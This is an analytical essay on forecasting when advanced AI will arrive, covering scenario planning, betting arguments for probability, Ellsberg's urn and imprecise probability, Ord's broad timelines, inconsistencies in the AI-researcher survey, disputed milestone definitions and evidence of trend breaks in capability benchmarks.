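Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around a single date. Planners would prepare for both a 2028 forecast and a 2045 forecast, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change if investment fell. An official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening cannot tell whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely.

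Many decisions can wait until a particular event happens. Under this approach, governments support research and training continuously, strengthen security when an AI system shows a dangerous ability, and adjust employment policy when jobs and wages begin to change. This is the most practical part of the case against probabilities, because nobody has to agree on when these events will happen.

Waiting for a warning sign before acting works only if the sign comes early enough. Sarma and colleagues expect that better unemployment insurance and retraining would take years of legislative and administrative work. If the preparation takes four years and job losses become widespread two years after the first clear sign, a government that waits for the sign will be two years late. To know whether it can safely wait, the government needs some estimate of how soon widespread job losses would follow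 the first sign, which is another timeline question.

Sarma and colleagues' triggers for reassessment are also hard to apply. One trigger concerns multi-week projects, and at METR's latest doubling time, AI would reach two-week software tasks around March 2027. But the trigger does not specify how often the AI must succeed or whether the projects must require judgment, so two officials could look at the same results and disagree about whether AI had met it. Another trigger is based on the automation of AI research, but AI companies hold most of the relevant data.

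Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that none of these alone changed policy dramatically. They may be right about how governments behave, but if crossing a threshold only starts another discussion, the plan loses much of its protection against delay.

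### Whether choosing scenarios already uses probabilities

Forecasters object that nobody can write a short list of futures without judging how likely each one is. Calling a future implausible means giving it a low probability without stating the number.

The published lists support this objection. The Centre for Future Generations excluded an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it thought this unrealistic. Hobbs and colleagues included a complete stall in AI progress, but four months later the Government Office for Science had no such scenario on its list and stated as a finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that reduced 15,116,544 possible combinations to four scenarios by finding clusters in experts' forecasts, so the scenarios can be no better as predictions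 than those forecasts.

Planners can reply that plausibility is only a minimum requirement. Among plausible futures, they can choose those with the gravest consequences and the least preparation, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. The Centre for Future Generations similarly left out futures in which powerful open models, which anyone can download, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Choosing scenarios this way requires people to agree only that a future's chance is not negligible, which they can often do even if they would never agree on whether that chance is 10 or 40 percent.

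The reply works for deciding what to study, but not for dividing a budget. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic enough scenario can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They favour investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise and the capacity to test AI systems. But they concede that on the shortest timelines many of these would not be ready in time, so even these investments are partly a bet on having a few more years. Convergence Analysis similarly concedes that if a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

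A rough probability may be enough for this. In the earlier example of two safety programmes, the quick one was worth 1 in both futures. The slow one was worth nothing if AI arrived in 2028 and 3 if it arrived in 2040. If p is the probability of the early future, the slow programme has the better expected result when

3 × (1 − p) > 1

which means that p is less than two thirds. Officials who put p at 20 percent and at 60 percent disagree widely about timelines, but both should fund the slow programme.

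Some forecasts do fall on opposite sides of the line, as Lifland's and Kokotajlo's did in August. An agency that consulted both forecasters would still have to choose one forecast or split its money between the programmes.

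## The view that a wide probability distribution is enough

An agency with two conflicting forecasts can also combine them into one wider distribution. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that AI reaches some milestone early at 15 percent, another puts it at 60 percent, and the agency gives their forecasts equal weight. The average is 37.5 percent, and the agency can use that figure to compare policies as it would at Level 2. People who favour this approach accept that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, but they think a planner who knows less should still use probabilities and spread them over more years.

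If this view is right, the levels on the scale of uncertainty differ only in how wide the probability distribution is and how much evidence supports it. Each future on a Level 3 list should get a probability, and so should each rival model at Level 4a. Even at Level 4b, the planner can reserve, say, 10 percent probability for something nobody has thought of.

### The argument from betting

The philosophical case starts from what people are willing to do. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey measured a degree of belief by "the extent to which we are prepared to act upon it". If 2 to 1 are the lowest odds at which a person would bet on an event, their degree of belief in it is one third. Ellsberg's "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961) quotes Ramsey's line, then attacks the theory that grew out of it.

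De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, used this idea to argue for the laws of probability. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, restates the argument using contracts that pay one pound of gold if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. Your probability for the statement is the contract's value to you in pounds of gold.

Suppose a planner thinks it worth paying $60 for a contract that pays $100 if an Automated Coder arrives before 2030, and $50 for one that pays $100 if it does not. A bookmaker sells the planner both for $110. Exactly one of them pays out, so the planner loses $10 either way. If the planner's prices are instead $40 and $50, and the planner is willing to sell at those prices, the bookmaker buys both for $90, collects $100, and makes $10. The planner is safe only if the two prices add up to $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and people are coherent if their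 probabilities don't allow one. Coherent probabilities are never negative, and a certain event has probability 1. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) reached a similar result from rules about choices. Under one of them, the Sure-thing Principle, people should ignore any outcome in which their options are equally good. If a war over Taiwan would make two chip companies' shares equally worthless, an investor choosing between them should consider only what happens without a war. Savage proved that someone who follows this rule and several others chooses as if they had assigned probabilities to events.

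None of these arguments needs a precedent or a record of similar cases. A planner can name a price for a contract that pays out if AGI arrives by 2030 as easily as for one that pays out if a house burns down. According to Ellsberg, this school therefore concludes that for a rational person "all uncertainties can be reduced to risks".

### Ord's broad timelines

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies this way of thinking to AI. Ord argues for a broad distribution partly because well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally good judges who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. He adds that the experts come from different fields, so no one person is well placed to weigh all their evidence.

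The other reason is that many experts have broad distributions of their own. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for short timelines, had a long tail of late dates in the forecast that Ord cites:

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
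| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to some time after 2050 | 3 to 100 years away |

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27 percent. By presidential term, the chances were 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for everything later. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and replying that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. That reply understates how informative the forecast is, but Ord prefers it to the answer "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean between three and five.

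Ord calls timelines "deeply uncertain", a phrase close to the one Lempert and colleagues use for cases without agreed probabilities, but his advice relies on probabilities throughout. A book takes about five years from planning to having an effect, including a year or more after publication. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, so a book has about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. A PhD, a new organisation or a new research field can still be worthwhile after the same discount if the benefit is large enough. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

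This advice depends on the distribution's median as well as its width. With Ord's median of 2038, even a ten-year project begun in 2026 has a better than even chance of finishing in time, but a five-year book begun that year does not with Kokotajlo's median of 2030. The comparison is rough because the two medians are for different milestones. Still, a writer who accepts that timelines are broad has to choose which broad distribution to use.

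Ord recommends hedging across the whole portfolio of work, which means giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety may go so far that they are betting on early arrival, and he thinks they should support more projects that need five years or longer. They should also expect a different world if AI comes late. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment may have made voters much more willing to regulate AI.

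How far to hedge also depends on how much good each kind of work would do, as in the choice between the quick and slow safety programmes. If early arrival has a 20 percent chance, work that helps only in that case has the higher expected value only if it would do more than four times as much good then as work aimed at late arrival would do if AI arrived late. Ord agrees that direct work now has extra value because few people are doing it. Those who want to concentrate on short timelines add that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. For these reasons, they can accept Ord's distribution but reject the portfolio.

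### People who reject the numbers

Ord's proposal is meant for people who disagree about dates, but others would reject any distribution, however wide. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) describes the norms by which people treat unprecedented events as beyond probability. Ngo mainly argues that these norms are a large part of why the rationalist community, whose members readily put probabilities on such events, fails to communicate effectively with everyone else.

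Some readers disliked the term "Knightian", and one preferred "model error", meaning the possibility that a forecaster's whole model is wrong. Ngo conceded that "Knightian" suggests an uncertainty nobody can reduce, when there are several ways to reduce it or break it into parts.

Opponents of such norms also object that the norms conflate making judgment calls with having no information at all. Forecasting the state of an airline in 30 years, unlike forecasting a dice roll, requires judgment calls about how to model the world, but forecasters normally make such calls. It is hard to find a real example of a decision made with no information. One can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before changing one's mind about AGI, or demonstrate a specific limit on prediction, as physicists can for the path of a pinball after many bounces, but declaring the whole subject beyond forecasting does neither.

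This is a good objection to anyone who says that nothing is known about AI timelines, since forecasters have years of data on computing power and benchmark scores. But it is little help to a committee if half the members think the question has no probability, because averaging the other half's figures won't produce a forecast that everyone accepts. The members then meet the "cannot agree" condition on the method as well as the date.

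### Ellsberg's urn

People who resist assigning a single probability have a better argument than the lack of precedent. Ellsberg, then at RAND, described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The table shows what four bets on the draw pay.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
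| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer I to II, and IV to III. If they were following probabilities, the first preference would mean they thought red more likely than black. The second would mean they thought black more likely than red, because III and IV pay the same on yellow and differ only on red and black. No set of probabilities fits both choices, which together violate the Sure-thing Principle.

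Both preferences favour the bet with known odds. The chance of winning is one third with I and two thirds with IV, while with II it could be anything from zero to two thirds. Knight had considered a similar pair of urns and thought that a person who did not know the proportions would have to act as if the colours were equally likely, but Ellsberg found that people did not feel they had to.

Ellsberg gathered these responses through informal questioning, but he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supported them. Some people, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said they would. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked, still wanted to violate the axioms after thinking their choices over.

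Ellsberg said people were troubled by ambiguity, which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. Signs of high ambiguity include scarce or conflicting evidence and wide differences between people's expectations. One of Ellsberg's examples is the outcome of research and development, and AI timelines fit this description closely.

A defender of Savage can reply that this kind of caution counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. Ellsberg imagines how a cautious person would answer. They would say of the best estimate, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high they would want to know how bad things could reasonably get. Savage himself admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and complained that no theory he knew of could make this notion precise.

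Ellsberg's urn example does not show that probabilities are useless for AI. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, an archival history of the dispute, classes his objection as "inside criticism", made by someone who accepted Savage's subjective approach in principle. He thought the approach was unquestionably right for anyone willing to rely on one definite distribution, and he did not try to prove that people who broke Savage's axioms were right to do so. But reasonable people can break the axioms deliberately and consistently, so a planner who refuses to choose one distribution for AI timelines is not obviously irrational.

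### A set of distributions

Imprecise probability is a middle position between using one probability distribution and using none. The planner keeps every distribution that the evidence does not rule out, and gives each event the range of probabilities found in that set. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is exactly one third, and the probability of black ranges from zero to two thirds. If people judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff, bet I is worth $33 and bet II nothing, while bet IV is worth $67 and bet III $33. They would therefore make the usual choices of I over II and IV over III.

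A planner with such a set can also avoid a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker. De Finetti's argument requires a person to buy and sell each contract at the same price. Suppose a planner's range for early arrival is 0.15 to 0.6. The planner will pay at most $15 for a contract that pays $100 if AI arrives early and at most $40 for the opposite contract. Buying both costs at most $55 and returns $100. The planner will sell them for no less than $60 and $85, so selling both brings in at least $145 against a payout of $100. The planner declines to trade at prices between these limits, and no combination of the bets the planner accepts guarantees a loss.

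Supporters of a single distribution can answer that planners often cannot avoid choosing. An agency can refuse to bet on AI timelines, but it must either prepare for early arrival or not.

### When the dispute changes a decision

Suppose that being unprepared for early arrival would cost $50 billion, and that preparing would prevent the whole loss. If the chance of early arrival is p, the expected cost of going unprepared is $50 billion × p. The agency should prepare if preparing costs less than that. One adviser puts p at 0.15 and the other at 0.6, so the midpoint of the range is 0.375.

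| Chance of early arrival | Expected cost of not preparing | Decision if preparing costs 10 | Decision if preparing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (best case) | 7.5 | Do not prepare | Do not prepare |
| 0.375 (midpoint) | 18.75 | Prepare | Do not prepare |
| 0.6 (worst case) | 30 | Prepare | Prepare |

If preparing costs 10, an agency that uses the midpoint and one that plans for the worst case both prepare, even if they disagree about probability theory. If preparing costs 20, only the agency that plans for the worst case prepares. The two methods lead to different decisions whenever the cost is between 18.75 and 30. Preparing is worthwhile under every distribution in the set if it costs less than 7.5, and under none if it costs more than 30.

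If preparing costs 20, the single-distribution answer depends on small differences in how the agency weights its advisers. The midpoint gives each adviser 50 percent. If the agency instead gives 56 percent to the adviser who said 0.6, the combined chance rises just above 0.4 and the agency should prepare. Few agencies could justify choosing 50 over 56. Supporters of the midpoint would say that this hardly matters, because at 0.375 the two options differ by only 1.25. They are right if 0.375 is a good estimate. But if the chance is really 0.6, not preparing is worse by 10 on average, and if it is really 0.15, preparing is worse by 12.5.

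Those two figures also show that planners without a single probability need not choose the worst-case answer. If the agency wants the smallest worst-case regret, it should not prepare, because 10 is less than 12.5. Ellsberg proposed a rule between the midpoint and the worst case. Applied to costs, it gives

cost of not preparing = ρ × 18.75 + (1 − ρ) × 30

where ρ is the agency's confidence in its best estimate, from 0 to 1. With ρ at one half, the result is about 24, so the agency prepares at a cost of 20. It would have to be about 89 percent confident in the midpoint before the rule told it not to. For a question as open as AI timelines, this favours preparing, though nobody has a standard way to measure ρ.

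Caution does not always favour preparation. Ellsberg warned that the rule tends to favour existing policies over new ones whose effects are harder to judge. Suppose everyone agrees on a 0.4 chance of early arrival, so going unprepared has an expected cost of 20. Preparing costs 10, but the chance that it works is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. At the midpoint of 0.6, the expected total with preparation is 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18, so the agency should prepare. At the worst case of 0.3, the total rises to 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24, so it should not prepare.

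The agency also has to defend the ends of the range. When preparing costs 20, the worst case supports it only if the highest probability in the set is above 0.4. If the agency decides that the adviser who said 0.6 isn't credible, and nobody else goes above 0.35, the worst case no longer supports preparing. Using a set instead of a single distribution means the agency has to decide whose views are reasonable enough to include, rather than how much weight each adviser deserves. Whom to include is often easier to settle, but people who want a particular answer can manipulate that decision just as well.

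### Stated numbers and reliable numbers

Opponents of probabilities have to concede that people can always state a number. An agency that refuses to spend 20 to avoid a possible loss of 50 acts as if the chance of early arrival were below 0.4. Its officials may have no exact figure in mind, and Ellsberg's urn shows that their other choices may not fit any single figure. But even for an unprecedented technology, they can still say whether they think the chance is above or below 0.4, and other people can then challenge that judgment.

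Supporters have to concede that stating a number does not show that it is reliable. Coherence is a weak requirement. One person can be 90 percent sure that AGI will arrive by 2028 and another 99 percent sure that it will not arrive this century, and neither is open to a Dutch book if their other probabilities are consistent with these. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes a worry voiced by Dawid and Galavotti that researchers in several fields see the subjective approach as "anything goes".

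A wider distribution is not necessarily safer, either. Ord puts 80 percent of the probability on dates from 3 to 100 years away and only 10 percent on the first three years. If the true chance for those three years is much higher, a government that relies on Ord's figure will prepare too little, as it would if it relied on a narrow forecast centred on the wrong year.

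## Whether the milestones are defined well enough to be dated

Anyone who gives a probability distribution for a milestone's arrival date, whether wide or narrow, assumes that people agree on what the milestone is. People may not agree on the broadest milestones. In one large survey, AI researchers' median dates for two milestones that look almost identical were 69 years apart.

### The survey of AI authors

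*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15 percent took part. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in an *FAQ* defending its method that it paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be much more likely to reply.

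One question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

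Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, no occupation should be left for people. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is not due to chance, since it also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

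Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but a rough check suggests that this is not the main one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists combined forecasts that give HLMI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2051 and full automation only a 20 percent chance. If the two are the same event and disruption explains the whole difference, respondents saw at least a 60 percent chance that disruption would delay it past 2051. It is hard to believe that AI researchers were that pessimistic about the next 28 years of science.

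The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real job may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. In the survey's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that people may have counted physical work only under occupations, or may have read full automation as requiring adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question rules out. In one chapter they also give HLMI a weaker definition from an older survey. Survey respondents probably mix up the definitions too, given that reviewers of the field do.

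Even under one definition, the form of the question matters. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance of arrival by a given year. Adamczewski lists the median answers:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 50 percent? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30 percent | 2 percent |
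| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation)? | 50 percent | 10 percent |

People asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of arriving typically chose one 20 years away, while people asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year typically did not reach 50% until 40 years out. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got 17 years (2040) for the first question and 34 years (2057) for the second. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of wording at 10 to 15 years, which is slightly too low for this case.

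The group forecast is also inconsistent within a single milestone. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That is three years longer than they expected HLMI to take, even though HLMI includes that task by definition.

Adamczewski pools the two milestones and gets a median of 2073. Pooling makes sense if respondents all had the same event in mind and the two wordings biased their answers in different directions, but if they pictured two events, 2073 isn't an estimate for either. The changes between survey rounds are more useful because the wording stayed the same. From 2022 to 2023, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the published answers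 predate the first reasoning models.

### Who decides that a milestone has arrived

A milestone's definition can fail because it is vague, or because it is precise about something that nobody outside a company can observe. The table compares five definitions that forecasters or companies use.

| Milestone | What counts as arrival | Who decides | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI, with outside experts under a 2025 agreement with Microsoft | Disputed |
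| Metaculus, weak question | One system passes four tests, all of them on a computer | Metaculus | Open, median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, strong question | One system passes four harder tests, one of them with a robot | Metaculus | Open, median November 2030 |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent across ten mental abilities | Whoever runs the tests | 57 percent for GPT-5, a 2025 model |
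| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company | Forecast for the next few years |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which work counts or how to measure "most", and does not exclude physical work. In January 2026 this led to a dispute about whether AGI had already arrived. The policy writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified as AGI, at least by the charter's wording. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

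Cotra's reading fits the wording better. By METR's measure, Opus 4.5 would fail about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and software was one of the areas where it performed best, so it is hard to call the model "highly autonomous". But a great deal of office work consists of tasks that take far less than five hours, and the charter does not specify whether to count single tasks or whole jobs. People can therefore have the same argument about every new model. A question about an announcement is much easier to settle. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and the answer was no.

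Metaculus needs questions that an administrator can settle, so it replaced the idea of general intelligence with lists of tests. The weak question requires one system to hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The strong question requires a longer and more hostile conversation test, exam questions, programming problems and the assembly of a model car. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the strong one.

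These tests are clear, but they can delay the answer for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A judge could identify a commercial model by asking for something its maker forbids, since most people would at least try to answer. The weak question would then stay open because of a company's safety policy. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless think that, overall, dates from prediction platforms are probably too early for AGI in the broad sense, because a question that someone can settle has to describe a narrower milestone, which is easier to reach.

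In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to quantify the broad sense. Their definition, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, requires the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from an established theory of human intelligence and adapted psychologists' tests to measure them in AI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the score rose by about 12 points a year, and a straight line through the two scores would reach 100 percent in early 2029.

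The line may mislead because it has only two points and because it tracks an average. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a model that was perfect at nine of them and had no long-term memory would score 90. Few employers would want that model, because it would forget each day's work by the next morning. A forecaster can extrapolate the average, but AGI on this definition does not arrive until the weakest ability also reaches the required level, and long-term memory was among GPT-5's weakest.

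The Automated Coder has a different weakness, which is that the AI Futures Project defined it by a choice no company is likely to face. Dating it therefore depends on asking managers which option they would give up, and they may not answer candidly or in public. Such a survey is feasible, though, and OpenAI came close to running one when it asked its researchers how much of the team they would trade for the newest model. The milestone is clear enough for insiders to date, but outsiders may learn of it late.

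These differences also affect comparisons between forecasters. FutureSearch (2026) tracks how several well-known forecasters have changed their dates, using the automation of most purely cognitive labour as a shared definition, and concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. A chart of this kind is good evidence of whether each forecaster's dates have moved earlier or later, but weaker evidence that one forecaster expects AGI two years before another.

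### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

In a 2025 essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no definition would make AGI an event worth planning around. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test in 1945, which left witnesses in no doubt that the bomb worked and changed military affairs at once. If AGI is defined by what AI can do, it may arrive without visible effect, because firms need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. If it is defined by AI's effect on the economy, people will recognise it only long after it has arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

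This is convincing for AGI as a general warning sign. It is less convincing for a milestone such as the Automated Coder, because AI that does a laboratory's programming can speed up AI research without depending on the rest of the economy. Even there, the effect may be gradual, since METR's November estimates already implied a speed-up before anyone had announced an Automated Coder.

AI's uneven abilities add to the problem. Sarma and colleagues expect that AI may stay exceptional in some fields and poor in others. If, for illustration, AI reached human level in one of ten fields each year from 2024 to 2033, it would master "most" fields in 2029 and "every" field in 2033. If the last field were manual work and took until 2060, only the second date would move, by 27 years. Both milestones in the survey are defined with "every" or "all", so their dates depend on when AI can do the hardest job.

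AI's abilities may also improve without a jump that could mark a milestone. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) describes a study by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT, who examined thousands of tasks from across the US economy and found that AI's abilities were rising steadily, without sudden surges. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since no point on a smooth curve stands out as the moment of arrival. But steady progress is also easier to extrapolate than progress in leaps, so a forecaster who picks a point on the curve can date it more accurately.

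Toby Ord accepts that AGI has a vague boundary but argues that the concept is still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly which step took them into the cloud, but it was still sensible to plan for it from the valley. The comparison works well for someone planning in 2015 or 2020. By 2026, people were already arguing about whether AGI had arrived, and Ord grants that the concept is least helpful at that stage.

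### What a sharp proxy leaves out

In practice, forecasters deal with vague milestones by dating a precise stand-in, such as METR's time horizons, so that they can say what would prove a date wrong. This helps, but precise milestones are harder to write than they look. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed to have failed, but Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. A milestone like this has to specify in advance, for instance, how much of the work people may do.

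The exact threshold can also matter. In Kwa's simplified timeline model, effective compute has to grow between 36-fold and about 24,000-fold for the automation of AI research to rise from 90 to 99 percent. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Two forecasters who agree about everything else could publish dates almost four years apart because one used 90 percent and the other 99, even though few planners would care which threshold they used.

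The larger problem is the gap between the proxy and what worries the planner. Training compute is the most precise proxy available, and Sarma and colleagues see why it appeals to officials, who can observe it more easily than a model's abilities. They also call it crude, because companies can stay just under a limit and the same compute can produce very different models. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a rule based on that measure would have flagged the older model first.

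Proxies for general ability can also fail to show when AI becomes dangerous. A reader responding to an AI Impacts post objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI or full automation, so progress towards them is a poor guide to when AI becomes lethal. A person can accept this reasoning without sharing the fear. Sarma and colleagues also think that systems well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, and note that several leading AI companies tie their safety rules to specific abilities of this kind rather than to general intelligence.

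As a proxy for effects on jobs and growth, the date of AGI leaves out most of what planners need to know. When Metaculus asked forecasters about the world five years after AGI, their median forecast for the share of Americans in work was 40 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. The middle half of the forecast ran from 18 to 56 percent. For annual growth of the world economy, the middle half ran from 3.4 to 11.6 percent. Only 28 and 35 people answered the two questions, so the figures are rough. But with a range this wide for employment, a labour ministry that knew the exact date of AGI would still not know whether to prepare for a bad recession or for the end of most employment.

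Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the arrival of an AI capability, which a single date doesn't separate. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it is deployed in widely used products, and later still it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

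The gaps between the stages can be larger than the uncertainty about when the first will occur. If AGI arrives in 2030 and spreads as slowly as electricity did in American factories, its effect on productivity comes between 2050 and 2070. If it spreads as fast as ChatGPT did, the effect begins almost at once. These dates span 40 years, while the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the strong question spans less than nine. A tighter definition of AGI could narrow the forecast but would not reduce the uncertainty about how fast AGI spreads.

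Some forecasters ask about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rates how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards count as a "technology of the decade" and the rise of humans as a "technology of the epoch". The panel's expectations rose between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. These ratings are closer to what a government wants to know, but even after the fact, two historians could disagree about where a technology belongs on the scale.

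Planners should start with the decision they face and choose a milestone that suits it. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An agency that protects power stations can ask when an AI model will first be able to break into a specified type of control system without help. Testers can check for this ability, and it matters as soon as one model has it. An agency that pays unemployment benefits should ask when claims from a given occupation will double. It can count those claims every month without deciding whether the software responsible is AGI.

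## Whether the trends will hold for long enough

Even if testers can check a milestone, a forecast of its date assumes that the underlying trend will last until then. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, or a jump to a new level from which progress continues at the old rate. AI has already had at least one, in 2024, when the best score on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast as before.

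### Telling a break from noise

A bent line has more adjustable numbers than a straight one, so it always fits past data at least as well. A better test is whether it predicts results that the analyst left out. Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures of capability. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early results and checked each curve's predictions against the results of models released in the next six months. Then it added one result, refitted the curves and repeated the check. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

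With so few models, a single unusual release can change which curve fits best, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison with individual results removed. It treated a curve as a serious alternative if it fitted better than the original best curve in at least 5 percent of these trials. On each measure, several other curves that bend upwards also fitted well. The analysis is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about its pace in 2028, because curves that nearly coincide today can be far apart by then.

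The date of the break also depends on the method. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024 for the ECI, with progress 90% faster afterwards, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon, with progress 40% faster. The slower rate before the break is less certain than the rate after it. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and even GPT-4's score from March 2023 has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Ho and colleagues add that a real acceleration may be gradual, in which case the break has no single correct date.

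Equal steps on the ECI may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. If the ECI's steps are also uneven, a doubled slope may partly reflect how Epoch AI built the index. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, and its growth sped up in the same year. This makes that explanation less likely, although both measures lean towards programming.

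Two models released in November 2026 scored above the earlier trend in ECI. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, and a straight line through their scores passes within 2.2 points of every one. Extended to 9 November 2026, the line reaches 168. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day with a score of 174 and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The 6-point gap is nearly three times the largest earlier miss and equals about five months of progress at the old rate.

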